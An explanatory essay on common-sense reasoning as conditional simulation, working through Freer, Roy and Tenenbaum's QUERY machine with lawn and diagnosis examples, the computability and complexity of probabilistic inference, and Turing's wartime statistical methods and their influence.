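# Common-sense reasoning by conditional simulation: Turing's legacy and the limits of computing probabilities

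## Programs, probability and two kinds of limit

Common-sense reasoning is the everyday ability to work out what is probably going on from incomplete evidence. One family of theories in cognitive science and artificial intelligence treats it as inference from a model of how the world produces what people see and hear. The reasoner takes in an observation and uses the model to work back to the likely causes. Even given the model and the observation, a machine cannot always carry out this inference. In some cases no possible program can do it, and in others a program can, but it would take longer than anyone could wait.

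Freer, Roy and Tenenbaum (2012), in *Towards Common-Sense Reasoning via Conditional Simulation*, gave the theory an exact form. They describe a machine called QUERY, which repeatedly runs a model of the world that includes random choices until a run fits the observation. Nobody has to write down a rule such as "fever and a sore neck suggest meningitis", because the rule follows from the model and the observation together. They trace these ideas to Alan Turing's work on computation, learning machines and statistics. They do not address speed, and they report that no general method can exist for inference from exact measurements of continuous quantities. Still, they hold that QUERY "covers nearly all of the situations that arise in practice". How much the proposal can explain about human thought, and how useful it is as a design for AI, depends on whether that is true and whether it is enough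 once speed matters.

### A wet lawn

Someone looks out of the window in the morning and sees a wet lawn. Perhaps it rained, or perhaps the sprinkler ran. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that it rains on 20% of nights and the sprinkler runs on 10%, that the sprinkler has no rain sensor, so that the two are independent, and that the lawn is wet exactly when at least one of them happened. Then 1,000 typical mornings look like this:

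| Rain | Sprinkler | Lawn | Mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | wet | 20 |
| yes | no | wet | 180 |
| no | yes | wet | 80 |
| no | no | dry | 720 |

Rain, sprinkler and wetness are random variables, meaning quantities whose values depend on chance. Before looking out of the window, the observer gives rain a probability of 0.2. This is the prior. The conditional probability of an event A given an event C is

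P(A | C) = P(A and C) / P(C),

as long as P(C) is greater than zero. Here C is "the lawn is wet", which has probability 0.28, and "rain and a wet lawn" has probability 0.2, so the probability of rain given the wet lawn is 0.2 / 0.28, or about 0.71. This is the posterior. The step from one to the other, conditioning, amounts to throwing away the 720 dry mornings and counting among the 280 that remain. The sprinkler's posterior is 100 / 280, about 0.36. The two posteriors add up to more than one because on 20 mornings both things happened.

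Bayes' rule is the same formula with its top line rewritten:

P(A | C) = P(C | A) × P(A) / P(C).

Bayes' rule is useful because people's models tend to run from causes to effects. It is easier to say how often rain wets a lawn than how often a wet lawn means rain. Suppose the observer now notices that the pavement beyond the fence is wet too. Rain always wets the pavement, while spray from the sprinkler alone reaches it one time in eight. Of the wet-lawn mornings, 200 had rain and 80 did not, so the posterior odds on rain given the wet lawn are 2.5 to 1. These become the prior odds for the pavement. Bayes' rule multiplies them by the ratio of the new clue's probabilities under the two explanations, 1 to 1/8, or a factor of eight. The odds on rain become 20 to 1, a probability of about 0.95.

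If the observer then checks the water meter and learns that the sprinkler ran, the probability of rain drops from 0.71 back to 0.2, because 20 of the 100 sprinkler mornings had rain. Nothing physical connects the rain to the sprinkler, yet learning about one changes the probability of the other. This is called explaining away. Freer and colleagues find the same pattern in an invented model of diseases. Once meningitis accounts for a patient's symptoms, influenza is hardly more probable than it was before anyone examined the patient. They also link explaining away to the difficulty of computing probabilities in such models, which makes sense because a reasoner can no longer consider the causes separately.

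With two causes this hardly matters, because the table has only four rows. But each additional yes-or-no cause doubles the table, so with 60 causes it has more than a billion billion rows.

### Machines, and a question no machine can answer

Proving that no program can do something requires an exact definition of a program. Turing (1936) gave one in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape of squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. At each step the machine scans one square, and its state and the contents of that square determine what it does next. It may write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change state. A finite table lists all the rules. Turing's first example prints 010101... forever and needs four states. A probabilistic Turing machine can also read from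 an endless tape of fair coin flips. A random variable like "rain" is then the output of a program that reads some of these flips.

Turing argued that these machines can do anything a person could do by following fixed rules with pencil and paper, and admitted that the arguments for this had to be, "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". This claim, now called the Church–Turing thesis, is not a theorem, but nobody has found a step-by-step procedure that the machines cannot carry out.

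Since a machine is a finite table, it can be written as a string of symbols, or even as a single number. The machine for 010101... becomes a 47-digit number. Turing then designed a universal machine, which reads the description of any other machine from its tape and computes what that machine would compute. This is why one computer can run any software. It also means that programs can take other programs as input, including copies of themselves, which creates problems.

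The halting problem is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the standard short proof that no program can do this correctly in every case. If such a program, H, existed, we could use it to build another program, q. Given the text of any program p, q uses H to check whether p would stop when given its own text as input. If H outputs yes, q loops forever, and if H outputs no, q stops. When q runs on its own text, H's output is therefore wrong in both cases, because a yes makes q loop forever and a no makes it stop. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so H cannot exist.

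If a program stops, running it for long enough will show that. Hamkins and Nenu point out that a machine can also detect when a program has entered an exactly repeating loop. But no general method can detect every program that runs for ever without repeating itself.

Turing's 1936 paper, which textbooks usually credit with this theorem, proved a closely related one, that no machine can tell, for an arbitrary machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol. Turing's machines were supposed to run for ever, printing digits, and the word "halt" does not occur in the paper. Stephen Kleene published the argument about stopping in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu nonetheless accept a qualified credit to Turing, because each question is so easy to turn into the other. Any program can be changed so that it prints an otherwise unused symbol just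 before it stops. The changed program will print that symbol if and only if the original stops, so a method for predicting printing would also predict halting.

A translation of this kind is a reduction. Reducing problem A to problem B means giving a procedure that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. This shows that B is at least as hard as A, so if A is unsolvable, B is too.

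The halting problem can be reduced to a question about a sprinkler. Suppose a controller runs some program p and opens the valve only when p finishes. Anyone who could work out, for every p, whether the valve will ever open could solve the halting problem. The example is slightly unfair, because nobody can simulate the controller properly either. If p never stops, neither does the simulation. Freer and colleagues exclude such models by requiring that programs halt almost surely, which means with probability one, but the halting problem still arises.

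### Noncomputable and intractable

A problem is noncomputable if no program can solve it, however long the program runs. It is intractable if some program can solve it but, under standard assumptions, none can do so in time that grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes this as the difference between what is decidable in principle and what is feasible in practice. An example shows why polynomials mark the border. On a problem of size 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, which a computer performing a billion steps a second finishes in a millisecond. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps would take the same computer about 40 trillion years.

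Both limits apply to probabilistic inference. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010), in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, note that when there are finitely many possible outcomes, as with the lawn, conditional probabilities are always computable, though perhaps not efficiently. But they also construct a pair of random numbers between 0 and 1 that a program can generate to any accuracy, even though no program can compute the distribution of the first given the value of the second. The difficulty arises because an observation such as "the soil moisture is exactly 0.3172...", with infinitely many digits, has probability zero, unlike "the lawn is wet", so P(A and C) / P(C) becomes zero divided by zero. Mathematicians have a more abstract definition of conditional probability for such cases, but it doesn't provide a general method of calculation.

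Doubling a computer's speed lets an exhaustive search include one more yes-or-no variable, so better hardware helps slightly with intractability, but it doesn't help with noncomputability. Mole (2025), in *Computational Complexity*, explains that applying either limit to brains requires an extra premise. For noncomputability, the premise is the Church–Turing thesis, extended to cover any physical system. Intractability also requires the assumption that brains have no exponential speed advantage over Turing machines, which Mole thinks is safe unless quantum effects matter to thinking.

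Intractability normally concerns the worst case, which can be misleading. Mole's example is the video game Tetris, for which researchers have proved that certain questions about a sequence of blocks are as hard as hard logic puzzles. The proof relies on sequences designed to be difficult, so we can learn very little from it about the random sequences that players meet.

### P, NP, #P and PP

Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them. Four of these classes matter for inference. Versions of the lawn question illustrate three of them if the model has hundreds of possible causes instead of two.

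P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a Turing machine can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a proof that a machine can check in polynomial time. "Could any combination of causes have produced this observation?" is an NP question because, although finding such a combination may be hard, a proposed one is easy to check by running the model with those causes. #P (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of counting problems that go with NP, such as how many combinations fit the observation. If all combinations are equally likely, the probability of the observation is that count divided by the total number of combinations.

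A question is in PP if some probabilistic machine, running in polynomial time, accepts with probability above one half exactly when the answer is yes. This definition, given in Computational Complexity's *Complexity Class of the Week* (2002), goes back to John Gill. The question "Given the wet lawn, is rain more likely than not?" can be put in this form. The machine runs the model once. If the lawn is wet, it accepts if it rained and rejects if it did not. If the lawn is dry, it flips a fair coin to decide. With the numbers above, the machine accepts on the 200 rainy mornings and on half of the 720 mornings with a dry lawn, 560 out of 1,000 in all. The total exceeds 500 exactly when rain is more likely than not given the wet lawn.

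For this lawn, running such a machine many times and taking a majority vote gives the answer quickly. In a large model, the acceptance probability may differ from one half by an exponentially small amount, and then it takes exponentially many runs to tell whether it is above or below. PP contains NP (*A Brief Introduction to randomisation*, University of Oxford lecture slides, 2019), so it is at least as hard as NP. Counting solutions is also at least as hard as NP, because anyone who knows how many solutions there are knows whether there are any.

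A problem is NP-hard (or #P-hard) if every problem in NP (or #P) can be translated into it in polynomial time. Tens of thousands of problems are both NP-hard and in NP, so a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of them.

Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question. The proof about halting is final, but a claim of intractability depends on an assumption, and in 2026 one popular assumption failed. The exponential-time hypothesis of 1999 held that 3-SAT, a standard NP problem about whether a logical formula can be true, takes time at least 2 to the power cn, where n is the number of variables and c is a positive constant. OpenAI proved it false in October. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm can also count the solutions. It still takes longer than polynomial time, so it doesn't resolve P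 versus NP or the difficulty of #P, but the many hardness results that assumed the hypothesis have lost their support.

In November, by contrast, Anthropic proved an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives the details. The theorem shows that polynomially many additions and multiplications are not enough to compute the permanent, a sum of products of a matrix's entries that is as hard to compute as anything in #P. An ordinary program can also do other things with numbers, such as look at their digits, so a fast method for #P remains logically possible. On 3 December 2026, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow advised readers not to expect AI to settle P versus NP itself soon.

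## What Turing contributed, and what he did not

Freer and colleagues present QUERY as bringing together ideas that Turing had at different times and for different purposes. Some of these ideas are necessary to define QUERY. Others only resemble parts of it, and the resemblance is easiest to see in hindsight. Reading Turing's work in chronological order helps to tell the two kinds apart.

### Numbers and oracles

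Turing introduced his machines in 1936 to define the computable real numbers. A real number is computable if some program can approximate it as closely as anyone asks. The number π is computable, although its digits never end. Most real numbers are not, because programs are finite texts and can all be put in a numbered list, while the real numbers cannot. The definition matters here because probabilities are real numbers, and a program that calculates one can often only approximate it more and more closely.

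In 1939 Turing introduced the oracle machine, a Turing machine that can consult an outside source of answers, including answers that no Turing machine could compute. Turing's oracle did not involve chance, but in 1956 de Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro replaced its answers with random bits, which gave them a formal definition of the probabilistic Turing machine.

### Weighing evidence at Bletchley Park

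Turing arrived at Bletchley Park, the centre of British codebreaking, in September 1939. He explained his statistical methods to newcomers in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (typeset edition, 2015), a paper that the British government kept secret until 2012. In one of his examples, three messages in an unfamiliar cipher each have V as the 17th letter and G as the 18th, which could be a rule of the cipher or a coincidence.

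To get a prior for the rule, Turing guessed a chance of 1 in 500 that a cipher fixes two neighbouring letters, 1 in 15 that they are the 17th and 18th, and 1 in 676 that they are V and G, which multiply to about 1 in 5 million. He then imagined a large number of ciphers chosen at random, with three messages from each. A cipher with the rule always shows VG in all three, while a cipher without it does so by chance about once in 309 million (676³). Turing rejected every imagined cipher that lacked the pattern. Among the rest, ciphers with the rule outnumbered those without it by about 60 to 1.

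This is the same operation as throwing away the dry mornings in the lawn example, and QUERY does it too. But Turing used it only to argue that the calculation was correct. He did not suggest generating the ciphers, and it would have taken about 5 million draws to find even one with the rule.

He also called the argument "to some extent fallacious", because it allows for only two possibilities, a permanent rule or pure chance. VG might be the rule for that day only, or the cipher might replace each letter with a fixed substitute and turn a common pair such as TH into VG. The same objection applies to any reasoner that conditions on a model, because conditioning can't add the true explanation if the model leaves it out.

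Turing also considered how much calculation a method required. In theory, all the intercepted messages together would identify the right key almost with certainty, but he thought a direct calculation from all of them "would obviously not be a practical method". He therefore worked with a manageable part of the evidence.

Turing used the odds form of Bayes' rule and called the ratio that multiplies the odds the factor in favour of a hypothesis. When clues are independent, their factors multiply, and logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. Ten times the base-10 logarithm of a factor is its score in decibans. One deciban multiplies the odds by about 1.26, and the wet pavement's factor of 8 in the lawn example is about 9 decibans. I. J. Good, Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, called the logarithm the weight of evidence. In *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*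 (1979), Good wrote that a deciban or half a deciban is about the smallest change in evidence that people can perceive directly. He hoped that the unit would one day improve the judgements of doctors, lawyers and other citizens.

### Scoring two messages

The deciban is named after Banbury, the town where printers made the sheets for Banburismus, Turing's attack on the German navy's Enigma cipher machine. *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) describes how Banburismus worked. The Enigma's operators fitted it with three rotating wheels from a set of eight, which gave 336 possible orders. The Bombe, an electromechanical device, took about 20 minutes to test each order, or 112 hours to test them all. Under favourable conditions, Banburismus identified the right-hand wheel, which left only 42 orders to test.

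To do this, the codebreakers slid one message along another, looking for the offset at which each pair of aligned letters had been enciphered at the same wheel position. At that offset, the machine had applied the same substitution to both letters in each column, so the enciphered letters matched wherever the original letters did. This happened in about one column in 17, because some letters are much more common than others in naval German. At a wrong offset, letters matched only by chance, in one column in 26.

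A match therefore has a factor of (1/17) / (1/26), or about 1.53, and adds 1.85 decibans to the score. A mismatch has a factor of (16/17) / (25/26), or about 0.979, and subtracts 0.093. Suppose that two messages overlap by 100 letters and that 10 of them match. The score is

10 × 1.845 − 90 × 0.093 ≈ 10.1 decibans,

so the odds that this is the right offset are about ten times what they were before.

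A score of 10.1 decibans can still leave an offset unlikely to be the right one, because the codebreakers had up to 50 offsets to consider for a pair of messages. If exactly one is right and all are equally likely beforehand, each starts at 49 to 1 against, and 10.1 decibans only improves this to about 5 to 1 against. Ten matches is also lucky, since correctly aligned messages match on average at about 6 letters in 100, which is worth only 2 decibans. At that rate, bringing the right offset to even odds would take about 800 letters, and Enigma messages had at most 200.

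Turing got round this by scoring runs of matches. If the word CONVOY in one message lies above CONVOY in another, six letters match in a row. Such runs occur far more often in real language than they would if letters were independent, so a run should score higher than its letters would separately. Turing needed data to set these scores, and he began the companion *Paper On Statistics Of Repetitions* (typeset edition, 2015) by pointing out that reliable values depend on information about repetition in plain language. With a better model of how people write messages, he could get more evidence from messages of the same length.

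Much of the mathematics Turing used was already known. Good notes that the statistician Harold Jeffreys already knew the theorem behind the factor. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had used the logarithm of the factor in 1878 and called it weight of evidence, though Turing did not know this. The American cryptologist William Friedman had published a version of the matching rate in 1922. Freer and colleagues credit Turing with the result that, on average, evidence never counts against the true hypothesis, but according to Good, the physicist J. Willard Gibbs had this inequality by 1902. Turing's own contributions were the unit, the scoring of runs and the application to inference.

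Turing also devised a way to learn probabilities from sparse data. German operators picked three-letter groups from a book of 17,576, and they had favourites. Zabell gives Turing's estimate for the probability of a group that has appeared r times in N observations:

(r + 1)/N × nᵣ₊₁/nᵣ,

where nᵣ is the number of different groups that have appeared exactly r times. Suppose that 300 groups have appeared exactly once in 1,000 observations. Adding up the formula over all the groups that have not appeared yet gives a probability of 300/1,000 that the next group will be a new one. Statisticians now call this the Good–Turing estimator (or Turing–Good, as Zabell has it), and it lets the data supply part of what would otherwise be a guessed prior.

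### Learning machines and random choices

After the war Turing took a different approach in his work on machines that learn. *Intelligent Machinery* (1948) introduces "unorganized machines", some of them networks of simple units with random connections, and suggests that a human infant's cortex is such a machine. Turing proposed to educate these machines by rewards and punishments, and he educated one this way until its organisation was similar to that of the ACE, a computer he had designed. The University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*, a timeline of his life and work, calls the report the "first manifesto of Artificial Intelligence".

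In Turing's scheme, pleasure tends to fix the machine's current character, while pain makes settled features vary at random again. Freer and colleagues find this "strikingly reminiscent" of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that samples from a posterior by making a long series of random changes. The likeness is real but rather loose, because the rules for making those changes ensure that each state turns up in proportion to its posterior probability, and Turing had no such distribution in mind. His scheme looks at least as much like reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

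In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then teaching it. He hoped that a child's brain contained "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", because then the program would be easy to write. The machine might draw conclusions by "scientific induction", and Turing expected some to be wrong. He thought it might also learn by induction which rules of logic to apply first. But he did not specify how the induction would work, and nothing in the paper connects it to factors or decibans.

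The 1950 paper does discuss random choices. Turing describes a digital computer "with a random element", which can follow an instruction to throw a die and store the result. He adds that an observer could not normally tell such a machine from one that used the digits of π. Later he recommends randomness for learning, and gives the example of finding the number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits (it is 81). One can try the numbers in order, or pick them at random until one works. Turing regarded learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher. He expected many kinds of behaviour to do so, and he preferred random search because systematic search might first have to cover a huge region that contains no solutions.

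Picking at random until something passes a test is very close to what QUERY does, and Freer and colleagues base their first example of QUERY on this passage. But a search can stop at any acceptable answer, while conditioning has to produce acceptable answers in the right proportions. If rain appeared in half of the lawn model's accepted runs, every run would fit the wet lawn, but the answer would still be wrong because rain should appear in 71% of them. Turing got the proportions right in his wartime argument about ciphers, but that argument involved no machine. His learning machine of 1950 had the random trials and the test, but no prior and no need for correct proportions.

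In a radio discussion around 1951, Turing considered giving a Turing machine an extra input tape with a random string of 0s and 1s. This is essentially the modern probabilistic Turing machine, which was formally defined five years later.

### From Turing to Good to Pearl

Zabell quotes Good's explanation that Turing did not publish the wartime statistical work because, after the war, he was "too busy working on the ground floor of computer science and artificial intelligence". Secrecy was another obstacle, since the authorities treated even general statistical methods as classified. Good published some of the ideas, starting with a book in 1950, and credited Turing without mentioning codebreaking. Good first revealed publicly in 1976 that he had worked at Bletchley Park.

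In 1961 Good published a "causal calculus", which Freer and colleagues trace in part to the wartime work on weight of evidence. It includes layers of causes in which an effect occurs if at least one of its possible causes produces it, as when rain or a sprinkler wets a lawn. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who introduced Bayesian networks to AI in the 1980s, later cited Good's calculus as a forerunner. A Bayesian network is a graph with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, together with the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. It can replace an enormous table of joint probabilities with many small ones.

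The small tables are enough because of conditional independence, an assumption that Turing had already stated clearly in his wartime paper. In another of his examples, with figures he admitted were probably wrong, one man in five dies of heart failure. A man has died in his bed, his father died of heart failure, and his bedroom was on the ground floor. These clues have factors of 8/3, 12/5 and 10 in favour of heart failure, and together they turn odds of 4 to 1 against into 16 to 1 on. The factors can be multiplied only if the clues are independent once we know whether the man died of heart failure. A Bayesian network represents this with arrows from "heart failure" to each clue and none between the clues.

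Pearl could not have read that example when he was developing Bayesian networks, because the paper was still secret. If Turing's statistics reached him, they did so through Good. Pearl's field also grew out of the diagrams of causes and effects that the geneticist Sewall Wright was drawing by 1921.

### Inheritance and resemblance

Freer and colleagues use the word "legacies" in their subtitle, but their abstract calls the proposal a "surprising convergence" of Turing's insights, which fits the evidence better. The universal machine is a direct inheritance, because QUERY takes other programs as input and runs them. The oracle machine is too, because the 1956 definition was built on it. Good passed on Turing's idea of the weight of evidence, which was one influence among several. The random tape is harder to count as an inheritance, because Turing's radio discussion was not published until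 1996, long after the idea had become standard.

Freer and colleagues acknowledge that Turing seems never to have published a proposal to combine learning machines with statistics. It is hard to know whether he thought of one, because secrecy would have kept him from explaining in 1950 where his statistics came from. Their own contribution is the claim that common-sense reasoning is conditioning, carried out on a program that describes the world. They connect this claim to Turing's broader outlook, citing his biographer Andrew Hodges for the view that Turing worked as a natural scientist who built models of nature out of computations. That may well describe Turing, but it also fits many other theories of the mind.

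Someone who started from Turing's 1948 report instead of his wartime papers could trace his legacy to neural networks, the main rival of the approach that Freer and colleagues propose. Freer and colleagues mention in a footnote that Turing's unorganized machines contain early ideas about neural networks, but they don't pursue the subject. A neural network learns by adjusting the connections between simple units, so nobody has to write down a model of how the world produces its data.

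## Conditional simulation and what it can express

QUERY takes two programs as input. The prior program, P, simulates some part of the world with random choices and outputs whatever the reasoner wants to know about. The condition program, C, checks the simulated world against what the reasoner has observed, and outputs 1 to accept it or 0 to reject it. Freer and colleagues define the machine in three steps:

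1. Run C on a fresh tape of random bits.
2. If C accepts, run P on the same tape, output the result and stop.
3. If C rejects, throw the tape away and go back to step 1.

In the lawn example, P outputs whether it rained, and C accepts if the lawn is wet. The two programs share a tape that fixes every random choice, and C can repeat any calculation in P, so both use the same simulated night. If P had its own tape, C would check the lawn on a different night from the one P reported on, and P would report rain with its prior probability of 0.2.

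### The price of an observation

In Freer and colleagues' first example, P draws a whole number from 1 to 180, all equally likely, and C accepts if the number is divisible by 2, 3 and 5. Only 30, 60, 90, 120, 150 and 180 pass. Conditioning raises the probability of each from 1/180 to 1/6.

Even drawing the number takes a loop, because the outcomes of a fixed number of fair coin flips cannot be split into 180 equally likely groups. P can read eight flips as a number from 1 to 256 and start again whenever the result is above 180. The number of repeats has no upper limit, but the loop stops with probability 1.

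Let c be the probability that C accepts a random tape, here 6/180 = 1/30. QUERY stops on try n with an output in some set A if the first n − 1 tapes fail and the nth passes and gives an output in A. The probability of this is (1 − c)ⁿ⁻¹ × P(A and C). Summing over all n gives P(A and C) / c, which is the conditional probability P(A | C).

The expected number of tries, T, follows from a similar argument. QUERY always makes one try, and with probability 1 − c it is then back where it started, so

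T = 1 + (1 − c)T, which gives T = 1/c.

On average, QUERY takes 30 tries for the number example and about 3.6 for the wet lawn, but about 3% of runs of the number example need more than 100. If C can never accept, for instance because it requires a number up to 180 that is divisible by 7, 8 and 9, QUERY runs forever.

The formula 1/c means that detailed observations take many tries. An observation with 60 independent yes-or-no details, each with an even chance of matching, would take about a billion billion. Freer and colleagues recognise that their procedure is rejection sampling, and they do not intend anyone to run it in practice. They use QUERY to define a distribution exactly. Faster algorithms can then target the same distribution, and people can agree on the right answer before anyone has found a fast way to compute it.

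### A fever and a sore neck

Freer and colleagues' main example is a program that generates imaginary patients, with 11 diseases, 7 symptoms and invented probabilities. For each disease, the program flips a weighted coin to determine whether the patient has it. The probability is 0.08 for influenza and 0.003 for meningitis. For each disease and symptom, another coin determines whether that disease, if present, causes that symptom. One more coin per symptom determines whether an unlisted cause produces it. The patient has the symptom if at least one of these possible causes produces it. This rule is called a noisy-OR because it applies logical OR to unreliable causes. The program needs 11 + 7 + 11 × 7 = 95 probabilities. QMR-DT, a real diagnostic model, had essentially the same structure, with hundreds of diseases and thousands of findings.

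Suppose a patient has a fever and a sore neck. In the invented table, fever appears for no listed reason with probability 0.06, and influenza causes it with probability 0.4. A patient whose only disease is influenza therefore escapes fever with probability 0.94 × 0.6 = 0.564, and has one with probability 0.436. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

| Patient has | Fever | Sore neck | Both |
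|---|---|---|---|
| no listed disease | 0.06 | 0.006 | 0.00036 |
| only influenza | 0.436 | 0.404 | 0.176 |
| only meningitis | 0.812 | 0.901 | 0.731 |

The last column multiplies the other two, because the symptoms are independent once we know which diseases the patient has. Bayes' rule in its odds form then compares each disease with no disease at all:

influenza: (0.08 / 0.92) × (0.176 / 0.00036) ≈ 42

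meningitis: (0.003 / 0.997) × (0.731 / 0.00036) ≈ 6.

Meningitis makes the two symptoms about four times as probable as influenza does. But influenza is so much more common that it is still the better explanation, by about seven to one.

These odds compare patients who have one disease or none, but the program also generates patients with several. Adding up all 2,048 combinations of diseases shows that C accepts about 3.5% of patients, so QUERY would need 28 tries on average. Of the accepted patients, 48% have influenza and 6% have meningitis.

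The same sums also quantify explaining away. The probability of influenza is 8% before anyone examines the patient and 48% once the fever and sore neck are known. If a perfectly reliable test then shows that the patient has meningitis, the probability of influenza falls to 9%, much as rain became less probable once the water meter showed that the sprinkler had run.

For each of the 18 variables, a doctor may know that it is present, know that it is absent, or not know. That makes 3¹⁸ = 387,420,489 possible states of knowledge, and the program together with QUERY defines an answer for each. The program needs 95 numbers, while a table of joint probabilities with no structure would need 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143. C can also express other conditions, such as "at least two symptoms" or "not both salmonella and tuberculosis". Questions can also go from diseases to symptoms. For example, a health official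 can condition on influenza and ask how often the patient has no symptoms.

The program is compact because it makes strong assumptions. It treats diseases as independent before any symptoms appear, although real diseases often occur together, and it doesn't let one disease cause another. Freer and colleagues acknowledge both points. If the assumptions are wrong, they will make millions of the program's answers wrong.

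### Learning the numbers

Freer and colleagues extend the program so that the 95 probabilities need not be fixed in advance. It first draws each one uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then uses the same table of probabilities to generate n + 1 patients. C accepts if the first n patients match the n patients on record and the last one has the current patient's symptoms. Tables that make the records more probable pass this check more often, so the accepted runs contain mostly tables that fit the data.

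For a single disease, the effect has a simple formula. Suppose that k of the n recorded patients had the disease. If its rate is p, the program reproduces those records with probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Averaged over all values of p, this comes to

1 / [(n + 1) × (n choose k)],

where (n choose k) is the number of ways of picking k patients out of n. The probability that the next patient has the disease is the average probability of producing the records and then one more case, divided by the average probability of producing the records. Almost everything cancels, which leaves

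(k + 1) / (n + 2).

With 8 cases in 100 records, the estimated rate of meningitis is 9/102, or about 0.088. With no records, the estimate is 1/2, which is far too high. This is because a uniform prior assumes that a disease nobody has data on is as likely as not to affect any given patient. In this case, a hundred records are enough to remove most of the error, and fewer would be enough with a better prior.

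This scheme needs no separate mechanism for learning, because QUERY treats the rate of a disease as another unknown and conditions on the records just as it conditions on symptoms. But by the formula for the average probability, QUERY would need about 19 trillion tries to match 100 records that include 8 cases of just one disease.

### Learning the arrows

The extended program's causal graph is fixed, so no number of records can correct it if it is wrong. Freer and colleagues therefore describe a more general program that also draws the graph at random. It chooses uniformly among all directed graphs on the 18 variables that have no cycles. It then picks random probabilities for each variable given its parents and generates patients from the resulting model. Conditioning this program on records gives a posterior over graphs.

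A graph's posterior probability depends on how well the graph fits the records on average, over all the probabilities that could go with it, not on its best fit. The posterior therefore doesn't favour complicated graphs, even though a graph with more arrows can always fit the records at least as well as the same graph with some arrows removed.

An invented example of 20 patients, 10 with a disease and 10 without, shows the difference. A symptom appears in 6 of those with the disease and 4 of those without. If the graph has no arrow from the disease to the symptom, one rate has to cover all 20 patients, and the formula above gives the symptom records an average probability of 1 / (21 × 184,756), or about 1 in 3.9 million. With an arrow, each group has its own rate, and the average probability is 1 / (11 × 210) for each group, or about 1 in 5.3 million for both. The average is therefore about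 1.4 times as high without the arrow. With the best-fitting rates, however, the graph with the arrow makes the records more probable, since rates of 0.6 and 0.4 make them 1.5 times as probable as a single rate of 0.5. Its average is lower because most pairs of rates fit the records badly.

If the symptom had appeared in 9 patients with the disease and 1 without, the arrow would have won by about 320 to 1. Freer and colleagues show that when two variables depend on each other, the odds in favour of an arrow typically grow exponentially with the number of records, but when the variables are independent, the odds against an arrow grow only about as fast as the square root of that number. They suggest that a prior favouring graphs with fewer arrows could make up for this imbalance. The preference for simplicity that comes from averaging is called Bayes' Occam's razor.

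The arrows in these graphs don't necessarily represent causation. In the example with 20 patients, an arrow from the symptom to the disease gets exactly the same score as an arrow from the disease to the symptom. The records show whether the two are related, but a preference for one direction has to come from the prior, or from an experiment in which someone changes one of them. Considering every possible graph also takes more data, so if the original picture of diseases causing symptoms is right, a program that assumes it will make better predictions from a small number of records.

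### Choosing by imagining success

QUERY can also choose actions. Suppose a doctor has two treatments and a simulation of each. P picks a treatment at random, and C accepts if the simulated treatment succeeds. If the better treatment is r times as likely to succeed as the other, it is accepted r times as often, so QUERY outputs it with probability r / (r + 1).

For a treatment that is twice as good, this is only 2/3, which is a poor way to treat patients. Freer and colleagues sharpen the choice by making C run k independent simulations and accept only if all of them succeed. Each treatment's chance of acceptance is then its success rate to the power k, so the better one comes out with probability

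rᵏ / (rᵏ + 1).

With r = 2, five successes raise the probability to 97%, and ten raise it to 99.9%. Psychologists and economists know this formula as a version of Luce's choice rule, R. Duncan Luce's model of human choices. As usual, the simulation needs many tries. With success rates of 60% and 30%, requiring ten successes takes about 330 tries on average.

The rule depends only on the ratio of the two success rates, so it gives the same result for 1 in 10,000 against 1 in 20,000 as for 80% against 40%. Freer and colleagues offer an alternative in which C compares a simulation of each treatment, accepts if only the proposed one succeeds, rejects if only the other does, and otherwise flips a coin. This gives the better treatment a probability of (1 + d) / 2, where d is the difference between the success rates. The tiny success rates now give 50.0025%, and the larger ones give 70%.

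A series of decisions is harder, because the best choice today depends on what the doctor will learn and do tomorrow. Drawing a sequence of actions in advance would not work, because it could not react to a test result. Freer and colleagues solve this with a program called POLICY. Given everything observed and done so far, POLICY proposes a random action and simulates what happens next, calling itself to choose all the later actions in the simulation. It keeps the proposed action if the simulation ends in success. They assume that every course of action ends within some fixed number of steps, so the calls eventually stop.

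In their example, a patient has an even chance of having a serious disease. An injection saves 95% of people who have the disease and kills 80% of people who don't. Without the injection, 10% of the sick survive, and so do all the healthy. There is also a test. Freer and colleagues' text gives its accuracy as 75%, but their results follow from an accuracy of 90%, which the figures here use. The chances of survival are:

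| What the doctor knows | Wait | Inject |
|---|---|---|
| no test result | 0.55 | 0.575 |
| negative test | 0.91 | 0.275 |
| positive test | 0.19 | 0.875 |

After a negative result, POLICY waits with probability 0.91 / (0.91 + 0.275), or 77%. After a positive one, it injects with probability 82%. Since it sometimes makes the wrong choice, a patient who takes the test survives with probability 0.76. This is still higher than the chance of survival from waiting or injecting straight away, so at the start POLICY tests with probability 40%, injects with 31% and waits with 29%. If it requires ten successes at each stage, it tests 98% of the time. Testing gives the best chance of survival because later choices can use the result, even though nothing in the program rewards gathering information.

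### The Church language

QUERY comes from the programming language Church. Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues (2008), including Roy and Tenenbaum, introduced Church for writing models as programs with random choices. It builds on Lisp, an old family of languages in which programs can handle other programs as data. Running a Church program draws one sample from the distribution that the program describes, and the command `query` draws a sample subject to a condition.

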